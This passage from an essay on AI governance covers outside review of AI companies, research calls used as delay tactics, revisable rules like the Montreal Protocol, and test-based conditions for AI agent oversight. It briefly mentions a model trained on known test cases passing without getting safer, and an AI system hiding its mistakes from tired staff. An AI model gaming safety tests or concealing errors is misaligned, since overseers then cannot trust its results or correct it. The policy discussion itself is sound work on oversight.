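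Some evidence suggests that outside review changes what companies publish. In May 2026, METR (2026) issued two versions of an earlier review of Anthropic's work on automated research because it expected the company to revise its public report. The effect is modest, but the history of leaded petrol suggests that things can get much worse when nearly all the research comes from companies that sell the product. A reviewer that depends on a company's cooperation may still hesitate to offend it, so several reviewers would be safer than one. Governments could also require companies to give reviewers access, so that a company could not punish a critical reviewer by withdrawing it.

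### When a call for research is a way to delay

Calls for more evidence can harm safety. In 1954, American tobacco companies ran newspaper advertisements promising to support research into smoking and health. In 1969, after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, the strategy was described in a memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson as "Doubt is our product". The companies benefited from keeping the question open long after the evidence was good enough to act on.

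An AI company could do the same by asking governments to wait for a better test of alignment, then asking for another when that test gave unfavorable results. Opponents of AI could also make endless demands by insisting on proof that no future model would cause harm, much as the Philippine court did with Golden Rice.

One way to recognise delay is to ask people who call for more research what result would change their minds, who will look for it and by when. Tobacco companies never said what finding would persuade them to stop selling cigarettes. The rule that applies during the wait also matters. Companies gain from slow research if they can release whatever they like until it is finished, and their opponents gain if nothing can be released until then. A temporary rule that burdens both sides gives both a reason to want an answer.

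### Rules that say when they will change

Governments can act on incomplete evidence and provide for the law to be revised as they learn more. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer while scientists were still working out what had caused the hole over Antarctica. The treaty required them to reassess the controls at least every four years from 1990, and let them tighten existing cuts without each country having to ratify a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. AI would be harder to regulate this way, because the ozone-damaging chemicals had fairly few producers and good substitutes were on the way. But the protocol is evidence that a binding rule can change as knowledge improves, and it had the regular procedure for revision that the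 first NIH guidelines lacked.

Anthropic's own safety policy, which ties precautions to what its models can do, shows what can go wrong without such a procedure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by the AI policy campaigner Nathan Calvin that the company had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since people wrote the early rules before they knew how to measure many of the dangers, but a rule does not bind a company that can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

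Anthropic's risk report also lists a change to the threshold for automated AI research, an area where METR later thought the July models might have crossed a warning line. If the company had said beforehand what evidence would justify such a change, outsiders could much more easily tell whether it had learned something or was evading the threshold.

A rule for AI agents could name that evidence. Suppose a company must have a person approve any action an agent takes on outside computer systems. The rule might lift this requirement for routine actions after independent testers had run 3,000 realistic tests without a serious violation, and restore it after any serious incident. The testers would have to keep their cases secret. Otherwise the company could train its model on similar cases and pass without making it much safer, as the experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 suggest. The testers would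 also need to replace the cases regularly, and a new model would have to start again.

### Who chooses the research questions?

Even with good tests of alignment, some questions will go unasked if the same people always choose what to test. Chen and colleagues had their AI agents work on failures that already had public benchmarks, because success on these was easy to measure. This was a sensible and fairly safe place to start, but as AI makes such research cheaper, developers may learn a great deal about flattery and deception in conversation and little about dangers that nobody has yet built a benchmark for.

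Commercial and practical pressures also affect the choice of research. Lindsey writes that his team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to research likely to help within about 18 months. Recent incidents make this shift easy to defend, but it means that other groups, such as universities and public funders, may need to support the slower work.

Medicine offers some evidence that people outside a research field would choose different research questions. In Britain, the James Lind Alliance brings patients, carers and clinicians together to rank unanswered questions about treatment. In 2015, Sally Crowe and colleagues compared those rankings with clinical trials registered in Britain. Drugs, vaccines and similar products made up 18 percent of the treatments in the priorities but 86 percent of those in commercial trials. Patients and clinicians more often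 wanted to know about treatments such as psychological therapy, physical therapy and education. The comparison shows that who sets the priorities affects which questions are chosen, but it doesn't show that answering the questions patients and clinicians chose would do more good.

An AI funder could set aside part of its budget in the same way. Nurses might ask whether an AI system hides its mistakes from tired staff at night, and bank engineers might ask how quickly they could switch off an AI system without stopping payments. People can ask these questions about alignment and control without already having an opinion about superintelligence.

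### Acting together without agreeing on everything

People who want a law usually need allies, and allies often become a camp whose members share donors, repeat one another's arguments and become reluctant to admit a weakness that would help the other side. A serious objection to asking everyone to stay independent is that the people who ignored the advice would probably win, because a researcher who lists uncertainties may lose to an organised group that doesn't.

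Allies can agree on a single measure without adopting the rest of each other's views. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement named conditions for ending the ban, but they were vague. If researchers remain divided, each side could deny that the other's experts count towards a scientific agreement. A more useful condition would specify the tests and who would judge them.

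Allies can also keep criticising one another. Amodei answered Calvin's complaints at length, accepted that Anthropic had made some of the mistakes he listed, and wrote that harsh criticism of powerful companies was healthy. Mowshowitz welcomed the reply but still disagreed with parts of it. Exchanges like this do a coalition little harm, and they make it harder for its members to treat every criticism as an attack.

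People can make a firm decision together even when they disagree widely about the danger. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. By the estimate of the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, that would lower the chance by two percentage points, or one in 50. By the sceptics' estimate, it would lower it by 0.012 points, or about one in 8,300. If both groups would accept the expense for a reduction of at least one in 10,000, both would adopt the precaution. They could then enforce it strictly while still arguing about the danger. They would disagree about a more expensive precaution that was worthwhile only if it lowered the chance by at least one in 1,000, and what they should do would then depend on which estimate was right.
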